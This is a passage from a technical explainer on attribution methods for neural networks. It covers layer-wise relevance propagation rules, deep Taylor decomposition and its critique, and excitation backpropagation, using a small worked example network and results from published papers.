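The z-rule therefore shares the weaknesses of gradient times input, including sudden jumps. In the small network, lowering *x*₁ from 1.01 to 0.99 while *x*₂ stays at 1 switches off unit 1. The logit barely changes, from −1.97 to −1.99, but the z-rule map changes from (3.03, −5) to (−0.99, −1). In a deep network, a small change to the picture can switch many units on or off. When Gibaru and Nyiri applied a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to VGG-16, the z-rule map changed by 1.5%, while the maps of the other rules they tested changed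 by 0.06% to 0.11%.

### Biases

The proof still works if the units have biases, as long as *z*ⱼ includes them. Conservation does not. Bach and colleagues show that a unit with bias *b*ⱼ passes down only

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right),$$

where *R*ᵢ←ⱼ is the portion that goes from unit *j* to unit *i*. If the contributions to a unit add up to 3 and its bias is 1, its input is 4 and it passes down three quarters of its relevance. With a bias of −1, its input is 2 and it passes down one and a half times what it received.

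Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation, as *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out, but the map then no longer equals gradient times input. Leaving it out can also reverse signs. For example, a unit whose contributions add up to −1 and whose bias is 2 is active, but dividing by −1 instead of 1 turns its positive contributions into negative relevance. Bach and colleagues also suggest restoring conservation by spreading the bias's share over the unit's inputs.

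### The epsilon rule

The contributions to a unit's input can nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99, the input is 1, and the z-rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 100 on one connection and by −99 on the other. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) calls division by small values the main drawback of existing LRP methods. In a ReLU network that uses the z-rule throughout, the map does not grow without limit, because a nearly inactive unit's relevance shrinks along with its input and the two cancel, as in the proof above. However, the unit still sends large amounts of opposite sign to the layer below, and its relevance and input no longer cancel if another rule in the layers above has changed its relevance.

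The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j ,$$

with the sign of zero counted as positive. It treats positive and negative contributions alike, as the z-rule does, but makes both smaller. Without biases, a unit passes down the fraction *z*ⱼ/(*z*ⱼ + ε) of its relevance when its input is positive, and ε absorbs the rest. A unit with a strong input loses little and a unit with a weak one loses a lot. Compared with gradient times input, the slope of 1 at each active unit becomes this fraction, and the whole map shrinks by the same kind of factor at the logit. The two methods are therefore equal only when ε is small enough to ignore.

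With ε = 0.01, the relevances in the small network are approximately (5.87, −4.91). With ε = 1 they are (1.25, −1.375), which sum to −0.125. The total relevance is negative even though the logit is positive, because unit 1 has the weaker input and loses half of its relevance, while unit 3 loses only a quarter. Whether a given ε is small depends on the scale of the network's activations.

### The alpha-beta rule

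Another way to avoid small denominators is to divide positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that later papers use, the alpha-beta rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^{-}}\right) R_j , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 ,$$

where *z*⁺ is max(0, *z*), *z*⁻ is min(0, *z*), and any bias joins the sum that matches its sign. Positive contributions share α times the unit's relevance and negative contributions share −β times it. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so the setting that later papers call α = 2, β = 1 would be α = 2, β = −1 in their notation.

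The difference matters because Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2 as an example, which in their notation gives negative contributions a positive share. This conflicts with their own aim, since they want the sign to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gibaru and Nyiri propose a variant with the same property, in which each unit's α is its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and the remainder goes to its negative contributions. Unit 1 has activation 1 and the largest in its layer is 3, so *x*₂, which lowers the unit's input, would receive two thirds of the unit's relevance.

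With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. This is the z+ rule, which can be derived using Deep Taylor decomposition. The hidden units of the small network receive (1, 0, 0), because only unit 1 contributes positively to the logit. The pixels receive (1, 0), because only *x*₁ contributes positively to unit 1. The pixel relevances correctly sum to the logit, but *x*₂ receives zero relevance even though removing it would raise the logit from 1 to 6.

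With α = 2 and β = 1, the logit passes 2 to unit 1 and −1 to unit 3. Unit 1 then sends 4 to *x*₁ and −2 to *x*₂. Unit 3 should pass down a total of −1, but both of its contributions are positive, so the two pixels share −2 and there is no negative contribution to receive the balancing +1. The pixels end up with (8/3, −8/3), which adds up to 0 instead of 1. Applied literally, the formula conserves relevance only if every unit that holds relevance has contributions of both signs. Using α = 1 and β = 0 for any unit without negative contributions would restore conservation and change the map to (10/3, −7/3).

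The best setting seems to depend on the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. This may be because the absolute amount of relevance cannot grow with α = 1, β = 0, but can triple at each layer with α = 2, β = 1, where a unit that receives 1 can send out 2 and −1. The total stays the same in both cases.

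### The gamma rule

The gamma rule keeps both signs but gives extra weight to positive connections:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_{k} a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^{+})}\, R_j ,$$

where *w*⁺ is max(0, *w*) and any bias joins the denominator in the same way. At γ = 0 this is the z-rule. As γ grows, the negative contributions receive less and less relevance, and for inputs that are never negative the rule approaches α = 1, β = 0. The extra weight also protects the denominator. For the unit with contributions 100 and −99, setting γ = 1 raises the denominator from 1 to 101, and the multipliers fall from 100 and −99 to about 1.98 and −0.98.

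| Rule | Hidden units | Pixels | Sum over pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (4, 0, −3) | (6, −5) | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (2, 0, −1.5) | (1.25, −1.375) | −0.125 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.2 | (2.67, 0, −1.67) | (3.46, −2.46) | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1.6, 0, −0.6) | (1.73, −0.73) | 1 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | (2, 0, −1) | (2.67, −2.67) | 0 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes maps more robust and brings them closer to the Shapley value. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that pixel, taken over all possible orders of adding the pixels. If absent pixels count as zero, the Shapley values in the small network are (4, −3). The gamma rule comes close with γ = 0.2 but overshoots with γ = 1, so a larger γ does not always bring the map closer.

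### Different rules at different depths

Composite LRP applies different rules to different layers of the same network. In the small network, for example, we can use the z-rule at the logit and α = 1, β = 0 below it. The z-rule gives the hidden units (4, 0, −3). Unit 1 then passes all 4 to *x*₁, and unit 3 passes −2 to *x*₁ and −1 to *x*₂, so the map is (2, −1). This map keeps the negative evidence from unit 3, which α = 1, β = 0 would have discarded at the logit, and avoids the large opposing values that the z-rule produces at unit 1.

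The developers of LRP give a fuller rationale. Samek, Arras and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a group that includes three authors of the original paper, made these recommendations for a typical image classifier:

| Part of the network | Recommended rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very top | z-rule, if at all | The function is still simple there |
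| Fully connected layers and topmost convolutions | Epsilon | It removes relevance from units whose contributions are weak or contradictory |
| Lower convolutions | Gamma or alpha-beta | Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels |
| First layer | zᴮ-rule for pixels, or w²-rule | Inputs may be negative |

They argue that the z-rule becomes noisy in a deep network because the gradient does. They also argue that a stack of convolutional layers is so nonlinear that the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate, and that assigning relevance to a region is more practical. Favoring positive contributions does this but loses some of the negative evidence.

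The w²-rule divides relevance by squared weights and ignores the pixel values:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{kj}^2}\, R_j .$$

If unit 1 held relevance 1, each pixel would receive 0.5, since its weights are 1 and −1. The zᴮ-rule also uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, *l*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^{+} - h_i w_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k \left(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^{+} - h_k w_{kj}^{-}\right)}\, R_j ,$$

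where *w*⁻ is min(0, *w*). Both rules come from Deep Taylor decomposition. Samek and colleagues also list a flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. It shows which region of the picture a unit can see, at a coarser resolution, but not which features in that region mattered.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers, but the developers recommend it for the lower convolutional layers. Their recommendation fits the reasoning behind the rule better, because opposing contributions have had the most chances to multiply in the lower layers.

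Researchers have also used composites on images other than ordinary photographs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains tissue-image classifiers by applying the epsilon rule (ε = 1) to the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies LRP to agents that choose actions based on images. It uses the w²-rule in the first layer and the alpha-beta rule elsewhere, with α = 1, β = 0 in some experiments and α = 2, β = 1 in others.

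The early case for composites rested on how their maps looked. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that composites worked well in practice on vision networks, but *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* observes that a best practice had "tacitly emerged" from visual inspection, without other evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls composite maps empirically more faithful to the model than those of any single rule.

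Samek and colleagues themselves report an exception to this. To explain a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, they used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 in every image layer. In earlier quantitative experiments on this kind of network, this rule had done better than a composite of the alpha-beta and epsilon rules. But on a typical image classifier, they find that it marks too much of the picture as relevant.

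For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they advise starting with α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer, since this rule has no parameter to tune. If the task has an objective measure of map quality, they suggest trying combinations of rules and parameters and keeping the one that scores best. The chosen map then depends on the measure as well as the network, so a high score on that measure is no longer independent evidence that the map is right.

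## Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation does not determine how a unit should divide its relevance among its inputs, and Bach and colleagues had chosen their LRP rules largely by trial. Deep Taylor decomposition instead derives the division by applying a first-order Taylor expansion to each unit in turn. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and three colleagues (2015), who had all worked on the original LRP paper, used this method to obtain the z+ rule, the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule.

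### Expanding the whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slope at a nearby point. If the function *f* is zero at that point, x̃, only the slopes remain:

$$f(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{x=\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon .$$

Each term of the sum becomes the relevance of one pixel, x̃ is the root point, and ε collects the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues describe a picture of a building whose root point is the same picture with the building blurred. The trees and sky are identical in both pictures, so their differences are zero and they receive no relevance. A pixel's relevance therefore depends on the choice of root point.

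The relevance map depends heavily on the choice of root point. Near the picture (2, 1), the logit of the small network is 3*x*₁ − 5*x*₂, which is zero at infinitely many points. The root (5/3, 1), which differs from the picture only in *x*₁, gives the relevance map (1, 0). The root (2, 1.2), which differs only in *x*₂, gives (0, 1). The nearest root, at about (1.91, 1.15), gives about (0.26, 0.74). In all three cases, the expansion is exact and the relevances add up to the logit of 1.

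Montavon and colleagues prefer the nearest root because it removes whatever the network has detected while changing the picture as little as possible. Finding it in a deep network takes a slow search that may fail. The journal version, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2017), adds that the nearest root of a large network often looks the same as the original picture, so a person can't interpret the difference between them.

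### One unit at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the difficult Taylor expansion of the whole network with many easy ones. It starts at the output and treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the activations in the layer below. For each unit, it finds a separate root point, expands the function around it, and assigns each first-order term to the corresponding input. The relevance of an input is the sum of the terms assigned to it from all the units above. The procedure then repeats one layer down.

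Montavon and colleagues first work this out for a network with one layer of ReLU units, whose outputs are summed, and with zero or negative biases. The relevance to distribute is the network's output. Activations cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only if they are all zero, and this is the only possible root point. The slope of the sum with respect to each activation is 1, so each unit receives relevance equal to its activation.

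The relevance of an active unit *j* is therefore its total input, *z*ⱼ. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a 2016 workshop paper, calls the inputs that make a unit active the "active set" and notes that the unit is linear on this set, so a first-order expansion has no remainder.

To find a root point, one moves from the actual activations *a* along a straight line, in some direction *v*, until the unit's input reaches zero. The slope with respect to input *i* is the weight *w*ᵢⱼ. The distance moved and the resulting share are

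$$a_i - \tilde a_i = \frac{z_j}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}}\, v_i , \qquad R_{i\leftarrow j} = w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde a_i) = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

The shares always add up to *R*ⱼ, whatever the direction. Choosing a propagation rule now amounts to choosing *v*.

### Four directions and four rules

Unit 1 of the small network has weights (1, −1), input (2, 1) and output 1. Its weighted sum is zero wherever *x*₁ = *x*₂, so all its root points lie on that line. The table shows which root point each direction reaches. For the zᴮ-rule, we assume that pixel values range from *l* = −2 to *h* = 2.

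| Rule | Direction *v*ᵢ | Meant for inputs that are | Root point for unit 1 | Shares of *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | *a*ᵢ | in any range that contains zero | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| w²-rule | *w*ᵢⱼ | any real number | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| z+ rule | *a*ᵢ if *w*ᵢⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | zero or positive | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| zᴮ-rule | *a*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ if *w*ᵢⱼ > 0, *a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ if *w*ᵢⱼ < 0 | between *l*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ | (1.2, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |

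The z-rule shrinks all inputs towards zero by the same factor. The unit's total input reaches zero only at the origin if the bias is zero, and before the origin if the bias is negative. The derivation also leaves the bias out of the denominator, which gives the version of the z-rule that conserves relevance.

The w²-rule uses the root nearest to the input, which lies in the direction opposite to the weight vector. This works for inputs that can take any value, but in a hidden layer the root may contain negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce. For example, unit 3 has weights (1, 1), so its nearest root for the same input is (0.5, −0.5).

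The z+ rule avoids this by lowering only the inputs with positive weights. If they all reached zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias would remain, so the unit must switch off at or before that point. For unit 1, the path lowers *x*₁ from 2 to 1 and leaves *x*₂ unchanged. Pixel *x*₂ receives no relevance because it has the same value in the picture and at the root point, which in effect moves its negative contribution into the root point.

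Pixel values are often negative, but they are bounded. The zᴮ-rule moves positively weighted pixels towards their lowest possible value and negatively weighted pixels towards their highest. Since the lowest value is at most zero and the highest is at least zero, the unit always switches off before the end of this path.

However, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that an input range does not determine the root point. For unit 1, the points (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) all have non-negative values. The point (2, 2) gives the shares (0, 1), which assign all the relevance to the pixel that lowers the unit's input. The nearest of the three is (1.5, 1.5), the root point of the w²-rule. The z+ path works for every non-negative input and needs no search, but it does not lead to the nearest root.

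### Inactive units and positive relevance

An inactive unit outputs zero, so its input activations are already a root point. The difference between the input and the root is therefore zero, and the unit passes no relevance down. Under the z+ rule, it also receives no relevance from above, as in LRP.

In a hidden layer, the w²-rule can assign relevance to inactive units. Applied at the logit of the small network, where the weights are (4, 2, −1), it would divide relevance in proportion to their squares, (16, 4, 1), and inactive unit 2 would receive 4/21 of the total. Montavon and colleagues use the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule only for the layer that takes the pixels as input.

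They call a map consistent if it conserves relevance and contains no negative values, and they prove that the w²-rule, the z+ rule and the zᴮ-rule satisfy both conditions in their one-layer network. Conservation follows because the shares add up. For the second condition, it is enough that no multiplier is negative. A square cannot be negative, and neither can a positive contribution. The numerator of the zᴮ-rule equals

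$$(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^{+} + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^{-} ,$$

where the first product has two non-negative factors and the second has two that are zero or negative. A positive logit therefore spreads through the network as positive relevance. The z-rule gives no such guarantee.

Deep Taylor decomposition assumes a score that is zero when the object is absent and positive when it is present. Many logits can also be negative. If a logit is negative, the multipliers would distribute a negative total, and every pixel would have zero or negative relevance.

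Because deep Taylor decomposition rules out negative relevance, it cannot show evidence against the class, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge. In the small network, the z+ rule at the logit gives all the relevance to unit 1, and the pixel map is (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2), depending on which rule the first layer uses. The w²-rule assigns half of the logit to *x*₂, although removing that pixel would raise the logit. This makes sense only in comparison with the root point (1.5, 1.5), because lowering *x*₂ from 1.5 to its value of 1 in the picture increases unit 1's activation.

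Consistency is also a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues describe two useless maps that satisfy it, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that puts it all on the first pixel.

### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a hidden unit's relevance no longer equals its activation. If the layer above uses the z+ rule, the relevance of unit *j* is

$$R_j = a_j\, c_j , \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^{+}}\, R_k .$$

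The factor *c*ⱼ depends on the activations of the whole layer and on the relevance above it, so it varies between images. Montavon and colleagues treat it as a constant and call the result a training-free relevance model. A unit's relevance is then a fixed multiple of its output, and the multiple cancels when the relevance is divided among the unit's inputs. The rules for one layer can therefore be applied at any depth without computing a root point. The approximation requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first.

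The journal version gives reasons for treating the factor as constant. An activation affects *c*ⱼ most directly through the sum in the denominator, and in a large layer one activation barely changes that sum. For networks with pooling, a second factor is the ratio between the pooled value and the sum of the activations in the pool. This ratio doesn't change when activations trade places or all grow in proportion.

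This argument has a gap, because the relevance *R*ₖ in the numerator also depends on the activations. In the small network, lowering *x*₁ from 2 to 1.8 reduces the activation of unit 1 from 1 to 0.8. The logit falls to 0.4, so the unit's relevance falls from 1 to 0.4 and the factor drops by half. Three hidden units are too few for anything to average out, but having more units would not by itself solve the problem with the numerator.

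Unit 1 holds all the relevance, so its true relevance near this picture is the logit, 3*x*₁ − 5*x*₂. The constant factor replaces this with *x*₁ − *x*₂. The z+ rule then places the root point at (1, 1), where the actual logit is −2 instead of zero.

Montavon and colleagues also designed an alternative, the min-max relevance model. It is a small one-layer network that learns to predict a unit's relevance from the activations below it by minimising the squared error. Relevance from higher layers acts as a negative bias, which can switch off features that don't fit the context. The model's maps conserve relevance only up to the prediction error.

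Montavon and colleagues compared the two models on pairs of handwritten digits. A network had to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The digit beside it, from 4 to 9, was a distractor. Both models put most relevance on the correct digit and gave maps of similar quality, which the researchers take as evidence that the constant factor is a reasonable approximation. Expanding the whole network around a point close to its nearest root left some relevance on the distractor and lost much of the total relevance.

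The agreement between the models is limited evidence. Map quality was judged by eye, and the min-max model had learned to reproduce relevance computed with the z+ rule in the layer above. The comparison could therefore reveal an error in the approximation for the lower layer, but not a problem with using the z+ rule at the top.

For large networks, Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free model, applying it to CaffeNet and GoogleNet with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z+ rule elsewhere. These networks have positive biases, which the theory excludes because a positive bias can keep a unit active when all its inputs are zero. The researchers treated each positive bias as an extra unit that can absorb relevance.

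Relevance fell on a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and both frogs in another picture. In a picture of sheep against a background of the same colour, much of the relevance went to the background. The maps covered whole objects, whereas squared gradients picked out a few pixels. The two networks' maps looked alike, which Montavon and colleagues count as an advantage over LRP, whose best parameters differed between networks. But a method that mainly followed the picture's visible structure would also give similar maps for different networks. In the same comparison, LRP's maps were sharper, assigned less relevance to irrelevant areas, and showed less of the grid pattern caused by the step size of the first convolution. Montavon and colleagues left explaining these differences to future work.

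### Root points and linear regions

Sixt and Landgraf examine the theory without the constant factor. They define deep Taylor decomposition as an exact recursion that, at each layer, differentiates the relevance function of the layer above, and they ask which root points this recursion permits.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, each a connected set of points with the same gradient. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root point lies outside that region, the gradient there can be completely different, and the error is unbounded.

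Sixt and Landgraf prove that the recursion does not relax this condition. The permitted region for a unit's relevance is never larger than the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer up to the explained logit. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a region may be tiny. Montavon and colleagues had turned to layer-by-layer expansion partly because valid roots of the whole network were too close to the input image to be useful. The proof implies that an exact layer-by-layer expansion would face the same restriction.

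Montavon and colleagues require non-positive biases so that the origin is always a root, but this does not solve the problem either. Sixt and Landgraf object that if every bias is −1, the output and the gradient are both zero at the origin, which places it in a different region from any active input. This is a valid objection to using the origin as the root point of the whole network. It does not affect the formulas for a single unit, because they follow the path towards the origin only until the unit switches off, and they use the slope from the active side.

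### Fixed and moving root points

What the exact recursion produces depends on whether the root points move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed within each region, Sixt and Landgraf show that the pixel relevance is

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x) ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With a root point at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input.

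The small network shows why the gradient returns. The z+ rule at the logit uses the hidden root point (0.75, 0, 3), since 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. If this point stays fixed, the relevances of the three units are 4(*a*₁ − 0.75), 2*a*₂ and −(*a*₃ − 3), which equal 1, 0 and 0 for this picture. Unit 3 has zero relevance, but its relevance still changes when the pixels change. The slopes of all three relevances with respect to the pixels add up to (3, −5), the ordinary gradient. The recursion is therefore no better than a single expansion of the whole network. The map can also jump, because a fixed root can jump from one region to the next, although Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient.

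If the root points move with the input, the slopes also depend on how they move. In the small network, unit 1 has a root value of 0.75 and relevance 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1. If the root value stays fixed while *a*₁ rises, the relevance rises at a rate of 4. If the root value rises as fast as *a*₁, the relevance stays constant, and if it rises twice as fast, the relevance falls. All three versions have the same root point for this picture, but they send different signals to the pixels, and the third has the opposite sign to the first.

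The theory doesn't restrict this movement, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. They call such a theory "clearly insufficient" and contrast it with the Shapley value, which four axioms determine uniquely.

This conclusion applies to the recursion in its most general form. Montavon and colleagues also recommend that the relevance at the root point be zero, that the root lie in the layer's input range, and that the map contain no negative values. Enforcing these conditions for nearby pictures as well would rule out many of the arbitrary explanations. The direction would still be open to choice, and for unit 1 that choice can move all the relevance from *x*₁ to *x*₂.

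Sixt and Landgraf also considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, which has no separate linear regions. The root point could then lie anywhere, but each layer would add another order of derivatives, and nobody knows how these long chains of derivatives would behave.

### How often the root points leave the region

Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points that the training-free method normally leaves implicit. Their network had three ReLU layers, ten inputs, ten units per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. The relevance values they computed agreed with those of Captum, a widely used software library, to within 10⁻⁸. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the original input.

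For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, whereas the theory requires 100%. The z-rule, the w²-rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100%. The test is lenient, because two points can have the same gradient and still lie in different regions. For the gamma rule, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so they cannot serve as versions of the input with the detected feature removed.

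The network was tiny and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf argue that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and they expect deeper networks to do worse because deeper networks have more regions. That is plausible, but the percentages do not show how often root points leave the region in a trained image classifier. The gamma rule was also added after the original derivation.

### What remains of the derivation

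The training-free model offers a partial defence because it treats the factor *c*ⱼ as constant, which makes a unit's modelled relevance linear wherever the unit is active, regardless of the layers above. The root points of the z+ rule are valid for this simplified function, even if they lie outside the linear region of the actual network. Montavon and colleagues presented the constant factor as an approximation, so finding invalid roots for the exact function does not contradict their algebra.

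Under this defence, the Taylor expansion explains the simplified function, so one has to show separately that this function resembles the classifier. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the factor could be constant only if the root point stays in the input's linear region, which it did not in their experiment. The main evidence for the defence is the handwritten-digit comparison, which covers one small network.

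Sixt and colleagues had criticized z+ maps for hardly depending on the deeper layers. Arras and colleagues, including Samek, who co-developed deep Taylor decomposition, suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with a very large number of layers. In response, Sixt and Landgraf reran their benchmark. This exchange concerns how the maps behave and does not answer the objections to the root points.

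Later advice on LRP has also shifted from using the z+ rule in every layer above the first to using composites of several rules. Sixt and Landgraf object that such advice rests on vague properties and leaves the choice of rule to the user. The theory allows many root points, so it does not determine which rule to use. PatternAttribution is meant to narrow the choice by learning the root points from data.

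## Excitation backpropagation

Excitation backpropagation divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in the same proportions as the z+ rule, but it comes from a model of attention instead of a Taylor expansion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, started from the Selective Tuning model of human vision. In that model, a signal travels up through the layers, then a winner-take-all process travels back down and selects the most relevant units. Each unit either wins or loses, so the map has only two values. Zhang and colleagues made the selection random, which gives each unit a probability of winning and produces a graded map.

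Excitation backpropagation was developed mainly to find a named object in a crowded picture, using a network that had learned only which objects pictures contain. The tests were designed around this goal, although the method was also meant to explain classifiers.

### A random walk down the network

Imagine a walker who starts at the logit for one class and steps down one layer at a time. From unit *j*, the walker moves to unit *i* in the layer below with probability

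$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k a_k\, w_{kj}^{+}} ,$$

where *a* is an activation and *w*⁺ is max(0, *w*). The relevance of a unit is the probability that the walk passes through it:

$$P(i) = \sum_j P(i \mid j)\, P(j) .$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the marginal winning probability. One backward pass computes it exactly for every unit, without simulating any walks. ReLU and max-pooling layers need no new rule, because each unit there passes all its probability to a single input, as in ordinary backpropagation.

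The method assumes two things about the units. First, their activations are not negative, since the fractions above would otherwise not be probabilities. Second, each unit detects some visual feature and responds more strongly the more certain the detection is. A high activation then means that the feature is present, and a positive weight to a unit in the next layer means that the feature is evidence for what that unit detects.

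Zhang and colleagues call connections with non-negative weights excitatory and all others inhibitory. They assume that activations are never negative, which is always true after a ReLU. An input with a negative weight can then only lower the unit above, so they exclude it from the competition. They also assume that a unit responds more strongly when the feature it detects is more clearly present, an empirical claim they support with earlier studies, including that of Zeiler and Fergus.

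Excitation backpropagation excludes negative weights and assigns inactive units probability zero, so the only possible path in the small network runs from the logit through unit 1 to *x*₁. The map is (1, 0), the same as under the z+ rule.

The walk starts with probability 1 whatever the logit is. If *x*₂ rises from 1 to 1.5, the activations become (0.5, 0, 3.5) and the logit falls from 1 to −1.5. Unit 1 is still the only active unit with a positive weight to the logit, so the map is still (1, 0). The map shows where the supporting evidence lies but not that the opposing evidence now outweighs it.

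The probabilities in each layer add up to 1 unless a positive bias keeps a unit active when none of its active inputs has a positive weight. The denominator for that unit is then zero, and Zhang and colleagues let the unit pass no probability on.

### Activations below zero

Some activation functions can return negative values but have a lower limit, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which never goes below −1. For these functions, Zhang and colleagues shift every activation so that the lowest possible value becomes zero, and then apply the same formula.

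The published equation adds the minimum value λ to the activation, which seems to be a sign error. For the hyperbolic tangent, whose minimum is −1, adding λ would turn an activation of 0.5 into −0.5. Subtracting λ gives 1.5 and guarantees the non-negative result that the argument depends on.

The shift also changes what the map measures, because an input can now receive probability without contributing to the unit. For example, if a unit has two inputs with activations 0 and 1, both with a weight of 1, the shifted activations are 1 and 2, so the first input receives a third of the probability. The zᴮ-rule likewise measures positively weighted inputs from their lowest possible value, but it also gives relevance to negatively weighted inputs, which excitation backpropagation ignores.

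### Stopping before the pixels

In a typical classifier, Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer rather than continuing to the pixels, because some pixel values are negative. They add up the probabilities of all the channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the picture. The method can be applied to the pixels of the small network only because both are positive.

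Stopping early also saves time. Each layer takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary backpropagation, because the method uses one forward operation to compute the denominators and one backward operation to distribute the probability.

Maps from higher layers cover more of an object but locate it less precisely, because units there respond to larger regions of the image. Maps from lower layers pick out smaller features. Zhang and colleagues tested layers on separate images and chose the fifth convolutional layer of CNN-S (an improved AlexNet), the fourth pooling layer of VGG-16 and the second pooling layer of GoogleNet. An enlarged map from one of these layers shows roughly where the evidence lies, but not which pixels within a unit's window mattered.

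### The contrastive version

In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the standard excitation backpropagation map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to winning units shared by many classes, and they introduced a contrastive version of the method to cancel out those units' contribution.

For each class, contrastive excitation backpropagation creates an imaginary second output whose incoming weights are the negatives of the original ones. If the original output detects elephants, the second detects "non-elephant". The method subtracts the second output's map from the first's and sets negative values to zero. Because the map depends linearly on the starting signal, the method can do the subtraction just below the logits and send the difference down in a single pass.

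In the small network, the original weights to the logit are (4, 2, −1), and the walk gives the hidden units (1, 0, 0). When the weights are negated to (−4, −2, 1), only unit 3 is both active and positively weighted, so the walk gives (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the second result from the first gives (1, 0, −1).

Unit 1 passes its value of 1 to *x*₁. Unit 3 receives 2 from *x*₁ and 1 from *x*₂, so it splits its −1 into −2/3 for *x*₁ and −1/3 for *x*₂. The pixels end up with (1/3, −1/3), which correctly shows *x*₂ as evidence against the class, something the plain map cannot do. Setting negative values to zero then gives the final map (1/3, 0), which loses this information about *x*₂ but keeps unit 3's reduction of the value for *x*₁.

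As long as no probability is lost, both maps sum to 1, so their difference sums to 0. The difference therefore has some positive values unless the two maps are identical.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) tested how much the maps depend on the chosen class. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed one map for the class that VGG-16 considered most likely and another for the class it considered least likely. With plain excitation backpropagation, the correlation between the two maps was close to 1 at every layer. With the contrastive version, it was closer to zero than for any other method they tested. The contrastive maps therefore depend more on the class, though Sixt and colleagues argue that the contrast does not address the cause of the problem in the lower layers.

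### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to measure how well a map locates an object. They compute the map for an object category present in the image and find the map's highest point. The point counts as a hit if it falls on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the percentage of hits in each category, averaged over the categories.

Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 test pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, where people had drawn boxes around the objects, and 40,137 validation pictures from COCO, where people had traced the outlines of objects in 80 categories. All three networks had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the output layer for the new categories.

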